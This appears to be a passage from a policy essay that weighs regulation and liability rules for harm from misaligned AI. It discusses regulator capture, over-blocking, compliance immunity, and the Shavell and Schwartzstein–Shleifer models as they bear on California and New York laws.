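The main objection to regulation is that regulators don't know what to require. If developers themselves can't reliably prevent misaligned behavior, a regulator can hardly specify how to do it. A detailed rule may force companies to spend money on precautions that don't work, and it will soon be out of date. This objection is strong against technical standards but much weaker against duties to test, keep records and report, because these help people learn what works.

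Rules can also deprive people of benefits they never hear about. A regulator will face public anger if it approves a model that later does harm, but few people will notice if it delays a model that would have helped find a cure, so it may block too much. Several Republican senators at the September hearing worried that regulation would let China overtake the United States. Thresholds such as California's reduce these problems by exempting most models, but they also leave most misaligned behavior to the courts.

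Regulators may also end up serving the companies they oversee, which economists call capture. The risk is considerable in AI because few people outside the leading companies understand the newest models. It was already common for these companies to have their own safety frameworks when California required them, and an industry body might write the next standards. Capture would do the most damage if a weak federal law replaced stricter state laws and protected companies from lawsuits.

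Supporters of combining rules with liability disagree about what a company should gain by complying. In Shavell's model, it gains only permission to operate and remains liable for any harm. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that compliance should sometimes reduce or even remove a company's liability. They point out that courts make mistakes and that the risk of an undeserved judgment discourages companies from doing useful things. Their argument applies when an activity benefits society more than it benefits the company, which is also Ramakrishnan's reason for preferring negligence to strict liability.

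Removing liability makes sense only if the standard is good enough that society has little to gain from further precautions. Regulators may eventually write such standards for ordinary uses of AI, but they cannot yet do so for misaligned behavior in the most capable models. Granting immunity for compliance in those cases would give developers less reason to look for better precautions. California and New York have so far kept to Shavell's approach. Their laws leave other legal claims in place, so a developer that complies can still lose a negligence suit.
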